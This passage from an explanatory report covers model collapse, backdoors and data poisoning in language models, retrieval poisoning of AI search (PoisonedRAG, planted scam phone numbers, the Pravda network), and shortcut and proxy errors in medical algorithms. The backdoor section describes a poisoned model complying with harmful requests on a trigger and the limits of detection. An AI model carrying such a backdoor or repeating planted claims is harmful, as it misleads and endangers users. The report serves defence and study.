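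The normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how fast variety can shrink. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the numbers spread). Fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 numbers from that one, and continue. The spread of a sample around its own average slightly understates the true spread, so each fit is expected to lose 1% of the variance:

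$$E[\sigma^2_{t}]=\left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{t},\qquad 0.99^{100}\approx0.37.$$

After 100 generations, 37% of the variance is left on average. A few runs that keep much more pull up this average, and half of all runs keep less than about 13%. Statisticians usually correct for the 1% lost on average in each generation by dividing by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the average variance at its original level, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks because random errors multiply from one generation to the next.

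*AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed the same drift in language models. Each model learned from the previous model's output. The probabilities became concentrated on fewer and fewer tokens, and eventually the text no longer resembled the original training data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) questioned the set-up in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* They kept the real data and added each generation's output to it, and their models did not collapse. The bell curve shows why. If we keep the first 100 real numbers, add 100 new ones each time and fit the next distribution to all of them, the expected loss of variance falls from 1% in the first generation to 0.25% in the second and 0.11% in the third, or $1/(100t^2)$ in generation $t$. About 98.4% of the variance remains however long the process runs, even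 though only 1% of the numbers are real by the hundredth generation.

Developers don't throw away their old archives, so the second set-up is closer to what they do. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) also describes keeping some of the human text as a simple remedy. It studies a more realistic case, where models learn from one another's output as well as their own. It finds that this can expose a model to ideas missing from its own data but can also make different models perform more alike.

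The remedy has limits, because an archive of human text from before 2022 contains nothing about a drug approved in 2026, and machine-made pages may make up much of the material on such subjects. People also mean different things by collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) uses the word only when some part of the model shrinks to zero or another trivial value, as the variance does in the first example. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) use a weaker sense, in which adding data stops improving the model. They found that this could happen in a simplified setting with as little as 1% synthetic data. A developer could therefore avoid the first kind of collapse and still waste computing power on data that don't improve the model.

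The most recent work suggests that collapse may not require training. *RAG Collapse* found that a model's responses also collapse when the documents it retrieves are its own earlier writing.

### Finding and removing backdoors

A developer can look for a backdoor before, during or after training. Before training, the developer can filter out poisoned documents. This can help because the number of poisoned documents an attack needs is fixed. A filter that removes 60% of 250 poisoned documents leaves 100, the number that failed in every run. An attacker could respond by planting 625, which would leave 250 after filtering. False alarms would remove little good data. If a filter wrongly flags one document in 1,000 in a set of 443 million, the developer loses 443,000 good documents, or 0.1% of the data. However, that is too many for anyone to read to find out whether there had been an attack.

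*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2025), cited by Souly and colleagues, shows that a model can be taught responses to particular trigger prompts without seeing either the prompts or the responses in training. Searching the training text for the trigger would not reveal this kind of poisoning.

Ordinary tests after training are little use for finding a backdoor. On eight standard benchmarks, the backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one. Guessing the trigger is not much better. One poisoned Llama model that Souly and colleagues examined complied with 96% of harmful requests when they included the exact trigger. With a similar phrase, it behaved normally 93% of the time, so a tester would have to come close to the trigger to see even occasional failures.

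Souly and colleagues also review methods that don't depend on guessing, along with their weaknesses. Software can flag unusual tokens in the input, but it would also flag genuine inputs, which are full of unusual tokens such as misspelt drug names. It can also reword the input to break up the trigger, but this fails if the trigger depends on meaning rather than exact wording. Other programs search the model's internals for suspicious parts or try to reconstruct the trigger from them. Developers can then remove those parts or train the model further on clean examples, though such training can be ineffective in large models. In *Sleeper Agents*, training directly on the right behaviour worked best, especially in smaller models.

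Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. Only the developer has this advantage. According to Li and colleagues, defences applied after training need access to the model's internals and a small set of examples known to be clean. A hospital that uses an assistant over the internet might have the clean examples but would not have the model's weights.

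## False web pages and documents read while answering

A false page can reach an assistant's user much faster through retrieval than through training. It only has to rank near the top of one search, rather than pass the filters that developers apply to training data and outweigh many accurate documents.

### How a search chooses pages

Software first turns the nurse's question to the hospital assistant into a query. The search program then scores pages against the query and ranks them, and the model receives only passages from the top few pages.

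The score measures relevance, or how closely a page matches the query. In a simple version, the query $q$ and the page $d$ are lists of word counts, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Suppose the query consists of the drug's name, "dose", "kidney" and "failure". A page containing only those four words and "50" scores $4/(2\sqrt5)\approx0.89$. If the page has "500" instead, the score is the same. A handbook chapter that contains the four words and twelve others scores only $4/(2\times4)=0.5$, so both shorter pages rank above it. Modern search programs compare meanings as well as words, and web search engines also use signals such as links from other sites. These signals may favour careful publishers, but they don't measure whether the dose is correct.

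The model may reject a page that contradicts what it learned in training. But on a new or obscure subject, it has little to compare the page with, and there may be few accurate pages to find. Golebiewski and boyd (2019) called such a gap in search results a data void.

Suppose someone publishes five false pages about a drug, and the search picks five pages at random from all those about that drug.

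| Accurate pages | False pages | Chance that the five include a false page | Chance that most of the five are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 12% | 0.007% |
| 20 | 5 | 71% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 5 | 100% | 82% |

The attacker does the same amount of work in every row. In practice he would also write his pages to match the question he expects, which would improve his chances on any subject.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *PoisonedRAG*, named after retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the term for answering from retrieved documents. For each chosen question, they added five false texts to collections of millions, and the model gave the answer they wanted about 90% of the time. Each text had to rank high enough for the search to fetch it and then lead the model to that answer. The system fetched five texts by default, so the false ones could take all five places even when the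 collection contained good answers. The attacker needs a way to add texts to the collection, which is easy on the open web and much harder in a hospital's own files.

Short Reddit comments like those that misled AI search summaries can also mislead research agents, which search the web and write up what they find. Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* credits this result to Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech. An attacker who posts on Reddit doesn't need a high-ranking website of their own, because Reddit already ranks well in search results.

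A false fact in a page misleads an assistant that is doing what its user asked. This differs from prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in the page work against the user's request.

### The BBC's hot dog test

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent about 20 minutes writing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", an article for his personal website. He ranked himself first, with 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event he had invented. Within a day ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) were repeating his claim, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Gemini copied his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, although it may just have been slower to find the page.

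Germain had picked a nearly perfect data void. Gizmodo found no measurable history of Google searches on the subject, and there was presumably little else to read about it. A single test can't show how often the method works, and answers to a well-covered question would have been much harder to influence. Germain expects AI answers to be good on Plato's main ideas and poor on product recommendations, local businesses and breaking news.

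Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that gave her the title, but it did not displace Germain. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he attributes this mainly to the other pages that by then mentioned his win. These included his own BBC story, which he thinks helped his claim in the search even though it said the win was made up.

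The AI companies later changed the answers. Gizmodo found AI Overviews stating that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT offered a hypothetical ranking with a different journalist at the top, and with further prompting it dismissed Germain's title as fake. However, correcting one answer does not stop these systems from repeating other false claims. Germain had also invented some traffic police skilled with hula hoops. When Scientific American's podcast presenter searched for them while interviewing him, AI Overviews described two of the invented officers.

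Companies do the same thing to sell products. Germain found AI answers that called a brand of cannabis gummies free from side effects, and others that recommended hair transplant clinics based on press releases. He also mentions an unnamed study of questions about the best product in a category. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first.

On 15 May 2026 Google extended the definition of spam in its search policies to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Gizmodo reported that the definition had not mentioned AI before. PPC Land (2026) notes that the change added no new rules and only clarified that the existing ones covered AI answers. The penalty is a lower ranking or removal from the results. This may deter a gummy company that depends on its own website, but probably not a fraudster who publishes on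 someone else's.

### False support numbers

The security firm Aurascape had already reported that fraudsters were getting false customer-service numbers into AI answers, according to Gizmodo. In September 2026 three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, described a much larger campaign under the name Dark Sourcery. Fraudsters publish posts, PDFs, reviews and fake help pages that list false contact details for well-known companies. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get one of these numbers and reach a professional-sounding call centre that charges far more than the official fees.

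The researchers' monitoring system found active attacks involving 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and several large banks, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability*. The fraudsters use university and government websites, forums and social networks, so a false number can appear to have several independent sources. Archived copies of a post may still supply the number after the original is gone.

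According to IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot*, the figure of 374 comes from the researchers' own company, Vigilance Security, and nobody has established the campaign's full extent. The figure counts brands and doesn't measure how often a chatbot returns a false phone number or how many people call one.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its reward programme for security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. That is a poor reason to dismiss the problem, because a false number that appears in one answer in fifty could still reach many people.

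The Norwegian broadcaster NRK identified three false airline phone numbers that fraudsters had spread through fake websites and Instagram so that AI systems would include them in answers. According to Dagens PS's *5 000 samtal till falsk SAS-support*, two telephone companies recorded more than 5,000 calls to these numbers after 1 September, and over 900 lasted more than ten minutes. Some callers probably found the numbers on Instagram or in ordinary search results, so AI answers may have caused far fewer than 5,000 of the calls.

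A company can leave a data void about itself. The Points Guy's *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Marcia Hannon needed to change a Swiss International Air Lines booking for a group of elderly travellers. The number on their tickets was disconnected, and she waited over an hour in the airline's online chat. She then called a number that Google displayed and signed a form that led to a $4,500 charge, which American Express flagged as suspicious.

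The same investigation found that Google's AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, gave a supposed "Primary US escalation line" for Swiss that came from a hacked fertility clinic website. Travel Noire's *Scammers Are Manipulating Google’s AI Search Results To Target Travelers* (2026) reports that a false number for the cruise company Royal Caribbean came from a hacked page of the US federal government. Google replied that it was continuing to strengthen its defences against spam.

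TechSpot's *PSA* (2026) reports that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, found fake shops in AI answers. Some were copies of well-known brands' defunct websites, so a search for the real shop could find only the copy.

The company Podqi asked three chatbots questions about some 151 brands, such as where to buy a brand and whether it shipped abroad. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky shop, 57% recommended it, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it. Smaller brands seemed to be the most vulnerable, as one would expect if data voids are to blame.

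### The dispute over the Pravda network

Researchers disagree most about the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network produces no original content. It has published millions of articles, but few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites an estimate that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

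The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in February 2025 that the network's real audience might be AI systems. It introduced the term "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model) for flooding the web with propaganda so that chatbots will repeat it. In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the group writes only of a "potential intent" to do this.

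In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread since April 2022. The chatbots repeated the false claims in about a third of their answers, according to a later summary by McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit. In NewsGuard's general audits, which are not limited to the Pravda network, the rate of false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, as reported in Cimpanu (2025), *AI chatbot disinformation doubles in a year*.

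Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, ran a similar test on the Pravda claims and found that 5% of answers confirmed a false claim. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each chatbot every question in four sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, for a total of 416 answers. They checked by hand whether each answer confirmed the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

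| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?" | 96 | 0 |
| Questions from NewsGuard's audit | "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" | 160 | 14 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | "Are US laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia?" | 160 | 20 |

Only 21 answers confirmed a false claim, and four of those cited Pravda links as support. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all types of question. Because the citations appeared only for narrow claims that reputable media had hardly covered, the researchers attribute them to data voids.

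The two headline rates measure different things. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its scoring rules, and for using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters. They also say it mixed up answers that repeated a claim as true with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's audit is best read as a stress test, which can show that chatbots fail under difficult questioning but not how often ordinary users see Pravda's claims or whether the network caused the failures.

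Alyukov's test has the advantage of published questions and repeated trials, but its 416 answers came from only 13 questions. Three of the four chatbots nearly always gave the same verdict when asked a question again, so the repeats add little information. The 5% rate also depends on the mix of easy and obscure questions.

Its results don't fully support the data-void explanation either. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, yet it never cited Pravda. Copilot cited Pravda in 28 of its 104 answers, far more often than any other chatbot, but rarely confirmed a claim. Data voids may explain why Copilot found Pravda pages, but most of the wrong answers must have come from something else, such as other websites, training data or hallucination.

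Alyukov and colleagues think hallucination is unlikely because several chatbots confirmed the same claims and none invented web addresses. But agreement on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence, since two chatbots answering at random would agree half the time. Gemini's verdicts also differed in 17% of comparisons between sessions, which suggests its answers were often uncertain.

Grooming and data voids are compatible explanations. A propagandist who floods the web will have most success on subjects with little competing coverage, whether or not he looked for them. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt that Pravda does it, because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk regardless of what Western media have covered.

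Their test also can't separate the effects of retrieval and training, because they used the chatbots' ordinary web versions. A better experiment would ask one model the same questions with search turned off, with normal search, and with search that excludes Pravda sites. If false answers fell only when the search excluded those sites, the cause would be retrieval. If they continued with search off, the cause would have to be the training data or hallucination.

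In November 2025, an informal retest reported by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checks. By then the claims had been widely publicized, so the original data voids may have filled. The retest therefore provides little evidence of how the chatbots would handle a more recent false story.

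### What the defences can stop

Ranking sources by reputation works best against publishers with known web addresses. ChatGPT and Gemini cited no Pravda sites in a combined 208 answers, while Copilot cited them in 27% of its answers. The products choose pages differently, but the researchers did not establish why. Reputation is much less useful when a fraudster has hacked a trusted website. A better check would be whether the site is a likely source for the claim, since a fertility clinic has no reason to publish an airline's phone number.

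Agreement between sources can help if the sources are independent. Suppose that five pages each have a 10% chance of giving a wrong dose. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.9%. If four of them copied the fifth, that chance is still 10%, even though five matching pages look like strong evidence. This matters for Dark Sourcery, which spreads one false number across many kinds of site.

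*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence in which the model answers from each passage separately and software then combines the answers, so a false passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. The defence is guaranteed to work only when a limited number of the passages are false. In the data-void example with three accurate pages, most of the five retrieved pages would usually be false, and no method of counting their answers could then recover the right dose. Zou and colleagues tried several defences against their own attack, including rewording the question and removing duplicate texts, and found them insufficient.

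A citation check compares an answer with the page it cites. Alyukov and colleagues report that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, and the check would catch some of these errors. But an answer that repeats a planted phone number would pass, because the number is on the cited page. Germain says that people click on links much less than they did with ordinary search results, so users can't be relied on to look further.

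Warnings are still rare. Of the 30 answers that cited Pravda without using it to support a false claim, only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented Pravda's version among "conflicting reports". ChatGPT did better in Podqi's shopping test, but it still warned about risky shops in only 24% of the answers that included them.

Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines detect data voids and pass a warning to the chatbot. The chatbot could then report that it found only one source, or decline to answer. This would have stopped the hot dog story, but a strict rule would also block many true answers about small businesses, whose own websites are often the only source. For a drug dose, the hospital can reasonably accept more refusals to reduce errors.

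They also propose that search companies work with news organisations to publish reliable material on neglected subjects before false stories fill the gap. Nobody can do this for every question, but airlines and banks could do it for their own phone numbers, so that there would at least be a correct page to find.

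## How algorithms reach wrong conclusions from genuine data

An algorithm can reach a wrong conclusion even if every record it learned from is accurate. Training picks up any pattern that predicts the answer in those records. The pattern may depend on which hospital took an X-ray, how doctors treated a patient or what people searched for that year. It can fail in another place or when someone uses the result for a different decision.

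Researchers often grade such algorithms by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect algorithm has an AUC of 1.

### X-rays that reveal the hospital

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no connection with the problem itself. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found one in programs that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They collected 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Because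 these rates differ so much, a program can do well by working out where an image came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image was enough to give an AUC of 0.861.

A program trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. The markers that distinguish left from right were among the most useful clues. The researchers also trained a program to detect pneumonia using images from both hospitals, and tested it on new images.

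| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The program achieved a high score of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined data, but scored much lower within each hospital, where recognising the hospital is no help. A developer who reported only the combined score would have greatly overstated how well the program assesses lungs.

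To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech's team built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When the rate was 5% at both, the program did about as well on Indiana's images as on new ones from the original two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital, the program did better on new images from those two hospitals, but not on Indiana's. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images from Indiana showed pneumonia. Programs trained on a single hospital's images showed no clear drop in performance on Indiana's.

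Many early programs for detecting COVID-19 had a cruder version of this problem. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published studies took their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five. Since the COVID-19 patients were adults, a program could score well by telling adults from children. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, programs lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Removing the obvious cues may not be enough. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* dealt with the age gap and cropped the images to the lungs, but its programs still learned to recognise where an image came from. The paper suggests that a COVID-19 ward might have had its own X-ray machine, which left a recognisable signature on every image.

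Language models can also take shortcuts. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of that year, including GPT-5, on medical exam questions with and without their accompanying images. Without the images, the models often still chose the right answer, so a high score on such questions is weak evidence that a model can read a scan. Trivial changes to the wording could also make them switch answers. The study used exam questions rather than real patients, and developers have since released stronger models, but anyone can repeat the test on a new model by removing the images.

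### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of program to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

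This is an example of confounding, in which a factor missing from the data creates a misleading link between two others. The rule described the past correctly. It was dangerous because the hospital wanted to use it to decide who should get the care that had made it true. The program had estimated

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, usual care}),$$

while the decision depended on

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma, sent home}).$$

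Suppose 11% of a hospital's pneumonia patients die. Among those who also have asthma, 5% die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A program trained on the hospital's records would correctly learn the 5% death rate, rank asthma patients as safer than average and recommend sending them home, where their risk would be 25%. Testing the program on more of the hospital's past patients would not expose the mistake, because those with asthma had also received intensive care.

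Neural networks were the most accurate programs in the 1990s project. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, the simpler method behind many hospital risk scores. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients. They could have corrected the neural networks for asthma, but they had no way to see what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually intensive care, and a network might have learned to treat pregnancy as protection against pneumonia.

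Caruana and his colleagues returned to the problem with a newer kind of model that shows each factor's effect as a graph a doctor can inspect and redraw. The asthma pattern appeared again in records of 14,199 patients. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably for similar reasons. The model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so in this case readability did not reduce accuracy.

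Repairing a model this way still depends on someone recognising the error. Any doctor would question the asthma rule, but a misleading pattern about an obscure blood test could easily go unnoticed. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, adds that the unrepaired model would be right for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, and asthma patients did die less often.

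### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train an algorithm to predict a proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. To find the patients with the greatest health needs, the program predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. This seems reasonable because sicker people usually need more care.

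The researchers compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median risk score, care went on to cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and his co-authors point to likely reasons, including practical barriers to reaching a doctor, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that brought automatic enrolment, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

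The program did not use race as an input, but this did not prevent the racial disparity. Testing how accurately the program predicted costs would not have revealed the problem, because those predictions were accurate. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The proportion of patients receiving extra help who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

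They also trained three new programs in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the roughly 3% of patients each program ranked highest.

| What the program predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
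| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, though the selected patients accounted for somewhat less of the total spending. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect proxy for illness, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. However, laboratory results and other measurements also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same risk score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

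### Google Flu Trends

A pattern that makes an algorithm useful can stop holding as the world changes. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many Americans currently had flu. Official figures, based on doctor visits, took a week or two to appear, and Google's engineers had found search terms whose popularity had risen and fallen with those figures.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, reported that Google's flu estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point were more than double the official figure. One likely cause was that some searches had risen and fallen with winter rather than with flu. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related health terms, which probably caused a distribution shift by leading more people to search for those terms whether or not they were ill.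 Simple projections from weeks-old official figures were more accurate, and Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

The service's estimates could be wrong even when every search was genuine. They needed regular comparison with the official figures, and combining the two sources would have corrected much of the error.

### Models that agree in testing and differ in use

Sometimes the data don't determine which of several patterns an algorithm should learn. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Many models fit the training data and score on the usual test equally well, so the choice among them depends on arbitrary details such as the random numbers used to start training. These models may behave very differently when conditions change.

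Epidemics provide a simple example. In a basic model, each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at first, and infected people recover at a rate of $\gamma$ per day. Early in the outbreak, the number of infected people grows as

$$I(t)\approx I(0)\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}.$$

Only the difference $\beta-\gamma$ affects this early growth. An invented disease with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.25$ and another with $\beta=0.35$ and $\gamma=0.10$ both have a difference of 0.25, so their early case counts look the same. But each infected person passes the first disease to $\beta/\gamma=2$ others on average and the second to 3.5. If nobody changes their behaviour, about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first and about 36% at the peak of the second. A hospital that chose a model by its fit to the early counts could plan for fewer than half the beds it needed.

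D'Amour and his colleagues found the same problem in much larger models. They trained image recognisers repeatedly, changing only the random starting point. The models did almost equally well on ordinary test images but differed much more on distorted ones. Programs for detecting eye disease in retinal photographs also performed differently from one another on pictures from a type of camera missing from their training data.

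Underspecification makes distribution shift harder to prepare for. A developer who has tested one model thoroughly can't assume that a retrained version with the same test score will work equally well with a new camera. Developers would be sensible to test every version under the conditions in which it is likely to be used, including difficult ones.

### Why most alarms can be false

An algorithm can also detect a condition fairly well even if most of its alarms are false. This happens when the condition has a low base rate, meaning few people in the population have it. Suppose a hospital uses a program to check 10,000 patients for a condition. The program has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of people with the condition, and a specificity of 90%, so it passes over 90% of people without it.

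| | Condition present in 2% | Condition present in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 1,000 |
| True alarms | 160 | 800 |
| Patients without the condition | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| False alarms | 980 | 900 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 14% | 47% |

With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and base rate $p$, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-c)(1-p)}.$$

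The program is the same in both columns. If a developer tests it on a ward where one patient in ten has the condition, then sells it to a hospital where one in fifty does, a much larger share of its alarms will be false. A nurse who doesn't know the base rate may read a program's "90% specificity" as a 90% chance that the alarm is right.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is uncommon among hospital patients but kills many who develop it. Early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital record software, released a program that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the program against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system.

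Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays, or 7%. The program raised alarms in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It caught the other 843, so only about 12% of the stays with an alarm involved sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. That review combined several outside studies of the program and arrived at 0.65, so Michigan's result was not unusual.

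Differences between hospitals probably explain part of the gap, but the program had other weaknesses. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which one of the researchers considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The program also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so this input can improve results on past records while giving doctors little new information.

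Epic replied that a higher alarm threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but the program would also have missed more cases than the 67% it already missed. Changing the threshold also has no effect on the AUC, which measures how well the scores separate patients with sepsis from those without it across all possible thresholds.

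Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems that had all made this adjustment. They set the alarm threshold separately for each system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

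| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Share of flagged visits with sepsis | Threshold needed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 14 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 29 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 37 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 35 |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, which had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same visits. But its results varied widely between hospitals. The program was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, yet a smaller share of its alarms were right there than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital also can't safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of 14, it would have caught fewer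 than 60% of its cases.

Even these figures overstate how easy the program is to use on a ward. A visit counts as a success if any score before the onset of sepsis crosses the threshold, but staff have to deal with each alert as it arrives. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that staff would have to check or silence between 21 and 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC at another site was 0.86 for whole hospital stays but only 0.62 for individual predictions, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

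The four-system study also left out some of the hardest cases. The program is unreliable in the first hour if a blood count isn't available, so the study excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

### Robodebt

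Australia's Robodebt scheme reached wrong conclusions from genuine tax records by using a simple rule, without machine learning. The scheme was meant to find people who had received too much income support. Recipients had to report their earnings for each fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the scheme averaged a person's yearly earnings, as recorded by the tax office, over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with the reported figures. If the average was higher, the system treated the person as having under-reported. The person could send evidence to disprove this, but anyone who failed to do so received a demand for money.

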